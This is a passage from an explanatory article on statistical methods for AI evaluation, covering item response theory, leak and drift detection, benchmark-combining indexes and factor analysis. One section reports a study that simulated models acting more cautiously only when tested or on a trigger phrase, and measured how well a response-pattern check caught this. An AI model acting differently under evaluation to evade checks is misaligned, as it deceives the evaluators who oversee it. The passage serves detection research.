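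Changes like this in an anchor item's difficulty are called anchor drift. Drift can also come from an outdated answer key, which may make a question harder for newer models and so shift the link in the opposite direction from a leak.

Evaluators can look for drift by comparing each anchor item's old and new difficulty. In this example, six items haven't changed and four have moved by 1.5 logits. If each difficulty estimate has a standard error of 0.3 logits, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.42, so a 1.5-logit change stands out. A leak that changed an item's difficulty by only half a logit would be hard to distinguish from estimation error.

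Using the median change instead of the average would fix the link here, because most of the anchor items are sound. If six of the ten had leaked, the median would be wrong by the full 1.5 logits, and the four sound items would seem to have become harder. The results can show that the anchor items shifted by different amounts, but identifying which ones leaked requires other information.

### Differential item functioning

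An item may also be easier for one group of models than for another group of the same ability, which is called differential item functioning. A group with higher ability would instead do better on all the items.

Suppose an evaluator picks 40 models from each of two families, matched by their scores on the rest of the test, and compares their results on one item:

| Family | Solved the item | Failed it | Odds of success |
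|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 1 |

The odds differ by a factor of 4, so the item is about 1.4 logits (ln 4) easier for family A. The 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.4 logits. With only ten models per family and the same success rates, the interval would run from −0.6 to 3.4, and the difference could be due to chance. Testing many items also adds errors, since a 5% significance test would falsely flag about 50 of 1,000 sound items.

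The item may have leaked to family A, or its format may resemble family A's training data. But family A may also be better at a skill that this item needs and most other items don't. Removing every flagged item would erase some real differences between the families. If the whole test had leaked evenly to family A, matching the models by score would hide the leak.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) measured how common such differences are between translations of the same test. Just over 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, answered each of two benchmarks, MGSM (school mathematics problems in 11 languages) and a version of MMLU in 7 languages. To allow for some languages being harder overall, the researchers used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking was most stable across languages. They then tested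 whether each remaining item was unusually hard or easy compared with its English version.

| Benchmark | Items with a significant shift | Range across languages | Average size of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 48.3% | 34% to 63% | 1.14 logits |
| Global MMLU | 31.8% | 21% to 69% | 1.50 logits |

Chance explains only a small part of the average shift. With 100 models and items of medium difficulty, estimation error alone would produce an average shift of roughly 0.3 logits. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM.

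These shifts affected rankings much less. Dhar and colleagues used the simple response curve to choose half of the items in one language, then scored models on those items in another language. The resulting ranking closely matched the ranking on that language's full test. For models left out of the calibration, the typical correlation was 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on MMLU. All the models answer the same translation, so an item that becomes harder usually lowers all of their scores. The shifts matter more for a claim that models reason worse in Swahili than in English, since a bad translation could also lower the Swahili scores.

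The items' discrimination varied much more across languages than their difficulty did. Agreement between the 11 languages' rankings of the MGSM items (from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings) was 0.54 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. An adaptive test that picks items by their discrimination in English may therefore pick items that discriminate poorly in another language.

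### Surprising response patterns

Evaluators can also check whether one model's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose a model with an ability of 0 attempts an easy item with a difficulty of −2 and a hard item with a difficulty of 2. It has a 78% chance of solving the easy item and failing the hard one, and only a 1.4% chance of doing the reverse. Both patterns give a score of 50%, but the second is 55 times less likely.

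For a whole test, the evaluator adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the answers the model gave:

l = Σ ln P(the model's result on the item)

The statistic l_z is the log-likelihood of a model's pattern of right and wrong answers, minus the value expected for a model of that ability, divided by the standard deviation. A strongly negative value means the pattern is surprising.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested this check on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. A refusal counts as a success, so "ability" means how strictly a model refuses. To imitate a model that behaves differently when tested, the researchers added a prompt that told a model to be as cautious as possible. The prompt applied to every request in some runs, and in others only to the model's weakest category or only to requests that contained a trigger phrase. The researchers set the check to flag 10% of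 ordinary models.

The check caught 90% of the runs that changed one category and 97% of those that used a trigger, but only 35% of the runs that changed every answer. The researchers explain in a forum post about the study that a model that changed uniformly looked like a normal model with a different ability. The typical uniform change raised estimated ability by 1.69 logits, compared with about 0.3 for the selective changes.

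Comparing each model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate for the same model caught 84% of uniform changes, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of each kind of change. The earlier estimate plays the same role as clean items do in detecting a leak, but new models have no earlier estimate to compare with.

If 1% of models behaved this way selectively and the check caught 95% of them, about 91% of the flagged models would still be false alarms. The researchers also used prompts to change the models' behavior, and a model trained to evade the check might be harder to catch.

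The same check can reveal that hard items have leaked, because the model will solve them while failing easier ones. It is much less useful when easy items leak, since the model would probably have solved those anyway. A surprising pattern can also have a cause other than a leak, such as a model being strong at mathematics and weak at coding.

### Too few models, or models too alike

Item difficulties are only as good as the sample of models behind them. In the best case, where every model has a 50% chance of solving the item, the standard error of its difficulty is 2/√N logits, where N is the number of models:

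| Independent models | Smallest standard error of an item's difficulty |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.58 logits |
| 50 | 0.28 logits |
| 100 | 0.20 logits |
| 400 | 0.10 logits |
| 1,000 | 0.06 logits |

These errors partly cancel when an ability estimate uses many items. They do more harm when evaluators pick items for a short test, because the items that look best often do so by chance. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* split its models in half and picked the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in the first half. In the second half, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, both sets of harmful requests. Adding priors that discouraged extreme estimates raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

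#### Related models

Takayama and Shimizu point out that querying the same model repeatedly reduces the noise in its answers but adds no independent evidence about the items. Their formula for the standard errors of item properties assumes that different models are independent, and they warn that related models may not be.

Many calibration sets contain several versions of the same base model. The correction for related items also works for related models. If 100 models come from ten families of ten, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5 after allowing for ability, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times what it would be for independent models, so the 100 models provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. A leak to one base model can also pass to all its descendants, whose results can then be mistaken for independent evidence that the leaked items are easy.

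#### Estimation methods

Jiang and colleagues tested four estimation methods in 18,000 simulated conditions. They took item properties and ability distributions from six language model benchmarks and generated results with three kinds of response curve. Because they knew the true values, they could check how well each method recovered the models' ranking and the items' properties.

| Method | How it works | Where it can fail |
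|---|---|---|
| Marginal maximum likelihood | Averages over an assumed distribution of abilities | Large benchmarks can make the computation infeasible |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Draws many random samples of plausible values | Large benchmarks can make the computation infeasible |
| Variational inference | Fits a simpler approximation to the plausible values | Rankings and item estimates can be unreliable when there are few models or their abilities don't follow a bell curve |
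| PSN-IRT | Uses neural networks to estimate abilities and item properties | The same as for variational inference |

Neither group of methods is reliable for large benchmarks with few models, which are common in AI evaluation. Calibrating smaller groups of items separately, as Li and colleagues did with HellaSwag, makes the computation easier but doesn't add more models. The simulated data also followed the kinds of response curve that the methods assume. Real results can depart from those curves because of leaked items and uneven skills, so errors may be larger in practice than in the simulations.

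Zhou and colleagues calibrated PSN-IRT on only 12 models but did not report how uncertain their estimates were. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds uncertainty intervals, which can show when two models are too close to rank. These intervals may be too narrow because they account for uncertainty only in the last layers of the neural networks.

#### Beyond the hardest item

Suppose the 200 hardest items on a test all have a difficulty of 3, and a new model solves 198 of them. Its estimated ability is 3 + ln(198/2), or 7.6. Solving one more would raise the estimate to 8.3, so one error in the answer key could move it by 0.7 logits. No model used for calibration was near that level, so the curve's shape there is also an assumption.

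Very hard items have the same problem. In *GIM*, a benchmark from Meta, the strongest model setup has an ability of about 1.6, but the middle 90% of item difficulties run from −3.3 to 10.3. For an item of difficulty 10, the curve would reach half marks at an ability of 10, far beyond any model tested.

A small change in the curve's slope, or discrimination, can greatly change an item's estimated difficulty. If the strongest setup scores 16% on an item, the item's difficulty is about 10 with a discrimination of 0.2 and about 7 with a discrimination of 0.3. The strongest setup got full marks on only about 39% of the problems, which is more direct evidence that the benchmark isn't saturated.

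### How GIM checks its calibration

*GIM* has 820 original problems. Meta released 615 of them and kept 205 private. It calibrated the problems on 53 setups, nearly all models at particular reasoning levels, with five language models as judges. Meta kept all 820 problems private until it had tested the models, so leaked problems should not have affected the calibration.

To check whether the scale depends too much on any one setup, the researchers left out each of the 47 published setups in turn, recalibrated the items on the rest, and used the new values to estimate the missing setup's ability. The new estimates differed from the originals by a median of 0.024 logits and a maximum of 0.063.

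This is reassuring for adding a model similar to those already calibrated. But 35 of the calibrated setups came from 11 models, so when the researchers removed a model at one reasoning level, the same model usually stayed in at other levels. Leaving out a whole model family at a time would be a stricter test of how the scale handles a new kind of model.

#### Public and private problems

The researchers also made two estimates of each setup's ability, one from the public problems and one from the private problems. The estimates had a correlation of 0.97 and a median difference of 0.13 logits, with no systematic advantage on the public problems. The "public" problems were still secret, so no advantage would be expected. Future evaluators can use these figures as a baseline for how much the two estimates differ without a leak.

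Meta plans to review any model whose two estimates differ by more than twice the standard error. That threshold may be too low. For the full benchmark, the reported 95% intervals extend about 0.05 logits each way. Scaling them to the sizes of the two sets gives an interval of about 0.12 for the difference, but the difference was larger than that in more than half of the setups without any leak. The intervals may be too narrow because five judges' marks of the same answer are counted as separate evidence.

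A threshold taken from the baseline would work better. About 5% of the setups had a difference above 0.45 logits, so flagging only larger differences would give few false alarms. But it would miss most leaks of 0.3 logits.

Private problems reveal memorized answers better than they reveal practice on similar problems. A model that had practiced on GIM's public problems might improve equally on the private ones, as happened with MuSR's unseen puzzles, and the estimates from the two sets would still agree.

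#### Unfinished answers

GIM also treats answers that a model fails to finish as missing data instead of wrong answers. At its highest reasoning level, GPT-5.4 failed to finish 2.3% of its attempts, and counting those as wrong pushed its average score below the score at the next level down. When GIM treats them as missing, the highest level ranks above the next one.

Leaving out problems where the run failed is fair if the failures come from unreliable servers. But failures happen more often on hard problems at high reasoning levels. If a model runs out of time because it can't solve a problem, leaving that problem out overstates its ability.

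### Why these checks need item-level results

None of these checks works with overall scores alone. Suppose the ten anchor items all have a difficulty of 0, and a new model has an ability of 0. If four of the items leak and become 1.5 logits easier for it, its expected score rises from 50% to 63%. A model that hasn't seen the items but has an ability of about 0.5 would have the same expected score. Their item-by-item results would differ, because the first model's expected success rate is 82% on the four leaked items and 50% on the other six, while the second model's is 63% on all ten.

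*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish each item's content, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. Its example is MMLU-Pro, which was designed to be harder than MMLU, but models released after June 2024 tended to score higher on it than models released before November 2023 did on MMLU. You can't tell from the overall scores how much of this came from better models and how much from contamination.

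The paper also introduces OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252, so some datasets still have too few models for precise calibration.

Calibration also depends on records of the test conditions. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two published MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, 63.7% and 48.8%. The evaluation software caused the difference, which is about 0.6 logits, as large as the error from the four leaked anchor items. Batzner and colleagues have built a shared collection covering 2,273 benchmarks. They say item-level results are rarely reported, and contributors to the collection don't have to include them.

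Publishing the items makes future leaks more likely, so Meta releases the calibrated values for GIM's public problems but only overall results for the private ones. As a result, outsiders can't check the private problems one by one. A compromise would be to publish every mark under an anonymous item number. Other researchers could then recalibrate the items, compare model families and look for surprising response patterns, but they would need the text of a flagged item to find out what was wrong with it.

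## What does combining many benchmarks into one scale achieve?

Few evaluators publish item-level results, but nearly all of them publish overall scores. The simplest way to combine scores from several benchmarks is to average them. The result depends on which benchmarks go into the average and which results are missing, as this invented example shows:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Average of available scores |
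|---|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | – | 73% |
| Y | 88% | 27% | 57.5% |
| Z | – | 50% | 50% |

Y beat X on the easy benchmark and Z beat Y on the hard one, so the right order is probably Z, Y, X. Averaging the scores instead puts X first and Z last, and X's developer could keep its model on top by never running the hard benchmark.

Filling in missing benchmark scores would help, but evaluators would learn little from them when comparing models released years apart. An old model would score near zero on today's hard benchmarks, and a new one would score near the maximum on the old ones.

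### Comparing models that share no benchmark

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat a whole benchmark much as item response theory treats a single item:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which corresponds to an item's discrimination.

Suppose both benchmarks in the example have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. The three models' capabilities then follow in four steps:

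1. X's 73% on the easy benchmark means log-odds of 1, so its capability is 1.
2. Y's 88% means log-odds of 2, so its capability is 2.
3. Y's 27% on the hard benchmark means log-odds of −1, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3.
4. Z's 50% on the hard benchmark puts its capability at 3.

Z is therefore two units ahead of X, although they never took the same benchmark. The curve predicts that Z would score 95% on the easy benchmark and that X would score 12% on the hard one.

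This depends on knowing the slopes. If the hard benchmark's slope were 2, Y's 27% would put its difficulty at 2.5, and Z's lead over X would shrink to 1.5. Y's results alone can't show which slope is right, but a second linking model's could. If the easy benchmark put that model's capability at 3, it should score 50% on the hard one if the slope is 1, and 73% if the slope is 2.

The slope depends on how much a benchmark's items vary in difficulty. Scores rise slowly over a wide range of capability if the items run from very easy to very hard, and quickly over a narrow range if they are all about equally difficult. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, bases its Epoch Capabilities Index on Ho and colleagues' method. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the index's scale to compare two benchmarks of equal difficulty.

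| Capability on the index | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar capability better, but it also goes from too hard to too easy much sooner.

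### Fitting the scale to real scores

Ho and colleagues, most of whom worked at Epoch, used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A full table would have 6,802 scores, so about four fifths were missing. Epoch had run a few of the benchmarks itself, with a consistent setup, and collected the other scores from outside sources. The researchers left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to link the benchmarks.

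They then fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by least squares. A program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. In a few seconds, it adjusts them to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values.

As with any ability scale, the benchmark results can't determine the zero or the unit. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, the pronoun test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The estimates changed little when they used other benchmarks instead.

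Real links can be weaker than the one in the invented example. In data that Epoch AI published from an early version of the index, only five models had scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. They scored 82% to 92% on GSM8K and 1% to 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. The curve is fairly flat at both ends, so these scores show that OTIS Mock AIME is much harder, but not exactly how much harder. Benchmarks of intermediate difficulty have to provide that information.

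### How well one number predicts the scores

To test the fit, Ho and colleagues repeatedly left out a tenth of the scores and predicted them from the rest. The predictions explained 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Predictions based only on each benchmark's difficulty would already explain part of that variation. Within individual benchmarks, the scale explained an average of 71% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40. The largest errors arose partly because some developers' models were stronger at coding and others at tasks with images.

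The researchers also tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It predicted the scores equally well, explaining 87% of the variation, but the two curves imply different distances between models. Going from 90% to 99% takes the same increase in capability as going from 50% to 59% on the straight line, but more than six times as much on the S-shaped curve. Using many benchmarks of different difficulty reduces this problem, because a model near the top of one will be in the middle of another. Still, the data support the order of the models better than a claim that one gap is exactly twice another.

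### The trend in capability

A common scale can track progress for longer than any single benchmark. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) among models that were the most capable when released. That is about the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort (2.65). On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a year's progress would raise a model's score from 50% to 63%. With a slope of 5, it would raise the score from 50% to 94%, which is why some benchmarks saturate so quickly.

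The formula contains no dates, so the method doesn't force the capability estimates to rise steadily. The rate of increase is 0.55 using data since 2023, but 0.42 when the sparser results from earlier years are included.

Researchers can also combine the scale with estimates of training compute to estimate how quickly training methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. They call this figure highly uncertain because estimates from three families of Llama models ranged from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction.

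#### Looking for sudden acceleration

Ho and colleagues also tested how quickly the scale would reveal a sudden acceleration in AI progress, for example if AI systems began to automate AI research. They simulated models whose capability rose at the historical rate and then twice as fast. Each simulated model took a random quarter of the benchmarks. They then fitted the scale to the resulting scores, drew a line with one bend through the leading models and checked whether the line became much steeper after the bend.

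With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months. But when the researchers simulated steady progress, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds of one by only about 2.6 (1/0.38). Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of an acceleration would raise that to about 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further. Epoch AI's summary for general readers mentions the detection time but not the false alarms.

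Real results could also be harder to interpret than the simulated ones, because the simulated scores followed the assumed curve and the noise affected each model separately. In real results, a change in how all developers train for benchmarks could look like an acceleration.

On the actual data, the method found a bend in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the threshold of 2. Later data make a real change more likely. Using results up to September 1, 2026, Epoch AI found that the leading models had gained 14 index points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. (On the index's scale, Ho and colleagues' 0.55 units is roughly 13 points.)

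Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. Developers can train reasoning models most easily on tasks whose answers a program can check, and the available measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming.

### Which benchmarks count, and how much

In a least-squares fit, each score counts once, whether it comes from 30 questions or 14,000. Suppose a model's result on a mathematics benchmark suggests a capability of 3 and its result on a coding benchmark suggests 2. If the two have equal influence, the estimate will be about 2.5. If someone splits the mathematics benchmark at random and enters each half separately, the estimate rises to about 2.7, although nobody has run a new test.

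Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and say the remedy is to fit the scale to individual questions. They used overall scores because many benchmarks have no published results for each question, and they preferred to cover a wider range of tasks and difficulties.

The same thing happens when several benchmarks test similar skills. The data included GSM8K, the hardest problems from MATH, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, so mathematics was counted at least four times. The researchers acknowledge that their collection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning, and suggest that users choose or weight benchmarks to suit their own purposes. They also refitted the scale 100 times after dropping benchmarks at random, and the yearly trend stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of the fits. This shows that no single benchmark drives the trend, but it doesn't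 rule out an effect from the lean toward mathematics, because random selections from the collection will usually lean the same way.

Epoch has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian method that estimates how noisy each benchmark is. A benchmark whose scores fit the common scale poorly now has less influence. This helps if its results are unreliable, but it also reduces the influence of a benchmark that measures something the others miss. Two nearly identical benchmarks can gain influence because their scores agree.

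### Benchmarks that nearly every model fails

A new benchmark is hard to place on the scale while all models do badly on it, because scores near zero give little evidence about its slope. If the best models score 2%, their log-odds are about −4. With a slope of 1, the benchmark is four units above them, or about seven years of progress at 0.55 units a year, but with a slope of 4 it is only one unit above them, or less than two years.

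Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, and they report much wider uncertainty for those difficulty estimates. The estimates of model capability are less affected, because results near 0% have little influence on them. The error matters more for predicting when models will solve the new benchmarks.

The index now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Once a model qualifies, all of its scores count, including those outside that range.

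### Different setups and missing results

Many of the outside scores came from different prompts, scaffolds or reasoning budgets. Ho and colleagues left out scaffolds built specially for SWE-bench Verified, partly so that a model tuned to one benchmark wouldn't get an unrepresentative estimate. When a model had several results under different settings, they kept the highest, which favors models that have been tested more often.

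Combining benchmarks limits the effect of a single inflated score. Models have about seven scores on average, so one score that is 14 points too high changes the combined result about as much as adding 2 points to all seven. Combining does not reduce the error if a developer's own setup inflates most of the scores.

Missing results can also bias a fitted scale, though more subtly than they bias an average. The fit accounts for difficulty, so omitting a hard benchmark doesn't by itself raise a model's estimated capability, but omitting the benchmarks where the model did worse than expected does. Suppose four benchmarks point to capabilities of 2.0, 2.2, 2.6 and 2.8. Using all four gives an estimate of about 2.4, while using only the best two gives 2.7.

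Epoch AI accepts that developers may pick flattering results, but notes that it also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which appear whether or not they suit the developer. This limits the bias for models with many independent results, though a model can qualify for the index with only four usable scores.

### Errors that many benchmarks share

Adding benchmarks, like adding items to a test, reduces only the errors that differ from one benchmark to the next, not an error that they all share. If e is the typical size of the separate error on each benchmark, s is the typical size of the shared error and n is the number of benchmarks, the typical error of the combined estimate is:

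√(s² + e²/n)

This table assumes a separate error of 0.4 units on each benchmark:

| Number of benchmarks | Typical error with no shared error | Typical error with a shared error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 64 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

When benchmarks share an error, increasing their number from 16 to 64 barely reduces the error in the combined scale. The remaining error of 0.2 units equals more than four months of progress.

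Contamination of a model's training data with many public benchmarks can produce such an error, and so can heavy training on exam-style questions. If such training becomes more common, it exaggerates the trend as well as distorting rankings. If it added 0.1 units a year, only 0.45 of a measured 0.55 units a year would come from other progress.

Ho and colleagues looked for this kind of error by comparing two groups of benchmarks from 2024 and later. At least one of eight major developers had published a result on each of the nine benchmarks in the first group, so developers might have optimized for them. None of the eight had reported results on the ten benchmarks in the second group. The models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is equivalent to about two and a half months of progress. But random divisions of the benchmarks gave differences at least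 that large 22% of the time on average, so the gap could be due to chance.

This makes it less likely that optimizing for particular benchmarks has a very large effect, at least for the average model. It doesn't rule out a large effect for one developer. The test could also miss a moderate effect because it uses so few benchmarks, and it can't detect practice that raises scores on both groups of benchmarks equally. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize for benchmarks more aggressively, so the index may understate how far those models trail closed ones.

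### The index in late 2026

According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Only differences between values are meaningful, unless researchers tie the scale to something outside the tests, such as how long people take to do the same tasks.

In the data from September 1, four models were within 1.5 points of one another at the top:

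| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

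The intervals show the uncertainty in each model's position relative to the two fixed models, so all models above GPT-5 share part of that uncertainty. Even so, gaps this small are weak evidence of which of the four was best.

The top score has since reached 173, according to Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.5*, which compares that model with 247 others. Epoch's September trend implied a score of about 169 for early December, with a 90% range of 165 to 175, so the new record is above the trend line but within that range.

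Some of the change may come from refitting the scale to new results. Claude Opus 4.5 was at 150.0 in September, three points behind Gemini 3 Pro. It is now at 152, one point behind, although neither model has changed. The shift is within the uncertainty Epoch reported, but someone comparing index values published on different dates could mistake it for progress.

#### Versions for mathematics, software and cybersecurity

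Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For mathematics and software engineering, Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in that field. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model that scores 160 overall. Such gaps can show where a model is relatively strong or weak, as Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports for Anthropic's models.

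The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch added 34 and refitted the scale to produce a cybersecurity version. This version therefore covers some models that have no general score.

These indexes can't show which field is advancing fastest. Epoch gives each model a single score across all fields, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, so the gap is 20 points even if GPT-5's lead is much larger in mathematics than in software engineering.

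### Choosing the weights by hand

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines benchmarks using weights it sets in advance. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives the weights for its engineering index as 30% for engineering knowledge, 20% each for science and reasoning, and 15% each for coding and other multi-step professional work. Its *Engineering Index* explains that the weights reflect how often engineers' tasks involve each capability, based on O*NET, a US database of occupations.

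This makes the index easier to interpret than Epoch's for someone choosing a model for engineering work. Anyone can see how much coding counts. Adding a fifth mathematics benchmark to the reasoning group wouldn't give mathematics more weight unless the company decided to increase it. In Epoch's index, a benchmark's influence depends on its slope, its noise and how many similar benchmarks have results.

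A weighted average is less suited to comparing models over long periods, because it doesn't separate a model's capability from the difficulty of the benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark worth 20% of an index becomes too easy, and the company that publishes the index replaces it with a harder one. A model that scored 90% on the old benchmark and 40% on the new one loses 10 index points without having changed. The company can retest current models to keep the ranking fair, but the new values aren't comparable with those it published before.

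Artificial Analysis also has a general Intelligence Index, on which Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 across ten benchmarks in June. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on that index, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5's 64.9 can't be compared with its 162.5 on Epoch's scale, because the Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores, while Epoch's scale shows a model's position relative to two reference models.

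## Do the results point to one ability or several?

An index such as Epoch's gives each model one number. That number describes the model well if every benchmark depends on the same ability. If models have several abilities that vary separately, the number also depends on how much the chosen benchmarks draw on each.

Suppose test items can draw on two skills, and every item has a difficulty of 1 logit. Model A has a level of 2 logits in the first skill and 0 in the second, and model B has the reverse. When an item needs both skills equally, a model's ability on that item is the average of its two levels.

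| Skills the item needs | Model A's chance of success | Model B's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Both equally | 50% | 50% |
| Only the first | 73% | 27% |
| Only the second | 27% | 73% |

On items that need both skills equally, models A and B have the same expected score and the same estimated ability, however many items they answer. On a test where 80% of the items need only the first skill and 20% need only the second, A would score 64% and B 36%.

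### How factor analysis works

Researchers look for separate abilities in the correlations between many models' scores. Factor analysis tries to explain those correlations with a few hidden variables, called factors. With one factor, a model's score on a benchmark is:

score = loading × factor + remainder

The score and the factor are both measured in standard deviations from the average. The loading shows how strongly the benchmark depends on the factor, and the remainder is everything specific to that benchmark, including chance. If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72.

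One factor can't always account for the correlations between benchmarks. Suppose two mathematics benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8, as do two history benchmarks, but each mathematics benchmark has a correlation of only 0.5 with each history benchmark. No set of loadings on one factor can produce all of these correlations, but a mathematics factor and a history factor can if the correlation between the two factors is about 0.6.

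Principal component analysis instead finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models, then the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. As Kearns explains, this method has no remainder term, so a quirk of one benchmark's format can end up in the components. In the mathematics and history example, the first component accounts for 70% of the variation, and the second, which contrasts the two subjects, accounts for 20%. A large first component therefore doesn't rule out separate abilities.

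Even random numbers produce some components that are larger than others, so researchers often use a check called parallel analysis. They generate random data with the same number of models and benchmarks, and keep only the components of the real data that are larger than the random ones.

### What a general factor can't show

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a general intelligence underlies people's scores on different mental tests. Language models' benchmark scores also have a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of their shared variation.

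Kearns describes three early studies. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analyzed 29 models on 34 tasks and found three related factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modeling. They had very few models for that many tasks, and the three factors fit the data poorly by the usual standards. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that explained 66% of the variation among 591 models, and Ruan and colleagues found a first principal component that explained about 80% of the variation among 77 models on seven benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported one factor that explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

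These results show that scores rise and fall together. At least four causes could produce that pattern:

| Possible cause | Why scores would move together | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| A shared capability | The same ability helps with every task | Training on one kind of task improves very different ones |
| Model size | Larger models do better at nearly everything | The correlations shrink among models of the same size |
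| Shared training data | Developers train on material for many benchmarks at once | The general factor predicts little about tests unlike the training data |
| Shared test format | A model that handles multiple-choice questions well gains on every such test | The correlations shrink when the formats differ |

The causes can also combine, since a larger model may have more of a shared capability. Differences in how models were trained can hide a general factor. This may explain why rankings on different benchmarks agree more after all models get the same practice.

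Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, one ability governs success at every task, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, but they work on all of them because customers want them all. The benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

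Comparing models from different years can raise the correlation between benchmarks even if the skills they test are unrelated among models from the same year. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, but it cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose two skills are unrelated among models released in the same year, and each has a standard deviation of 1 logit. If progress over several years shifts both skills by the same amount, and those shifts have a standard deviation of 2 logits, the correlation across all the models is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8.

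### How much of the general factor is model size?

Kearns tested whether model size explains the general factor, using 4,395 models' scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of results for open models. The scores covered 19 kinds of multiple-choice task from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that the number of parameters predicts. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but among models of the same size, those that do well on one task still tend to do well on others.

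An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation. The number of parameters explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns concludes that the factor is an illusory stand-in for size, and proposes a model that separates size from capabilities:

capability = w × ln(number of parameters) + other differences between models

adjusted score = loadings × capabilities + remainder

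The adjusted score is the log-odds of success after a correction for guessing, and w measures how strongly each capability depends on size. No factor dominates in this model, as the three largest account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns links the first mainly to simple counting and reading of formulas, the second to reasoning and to judgments such as spotting sarcasm, and the third to keeping track of changes over several steps.

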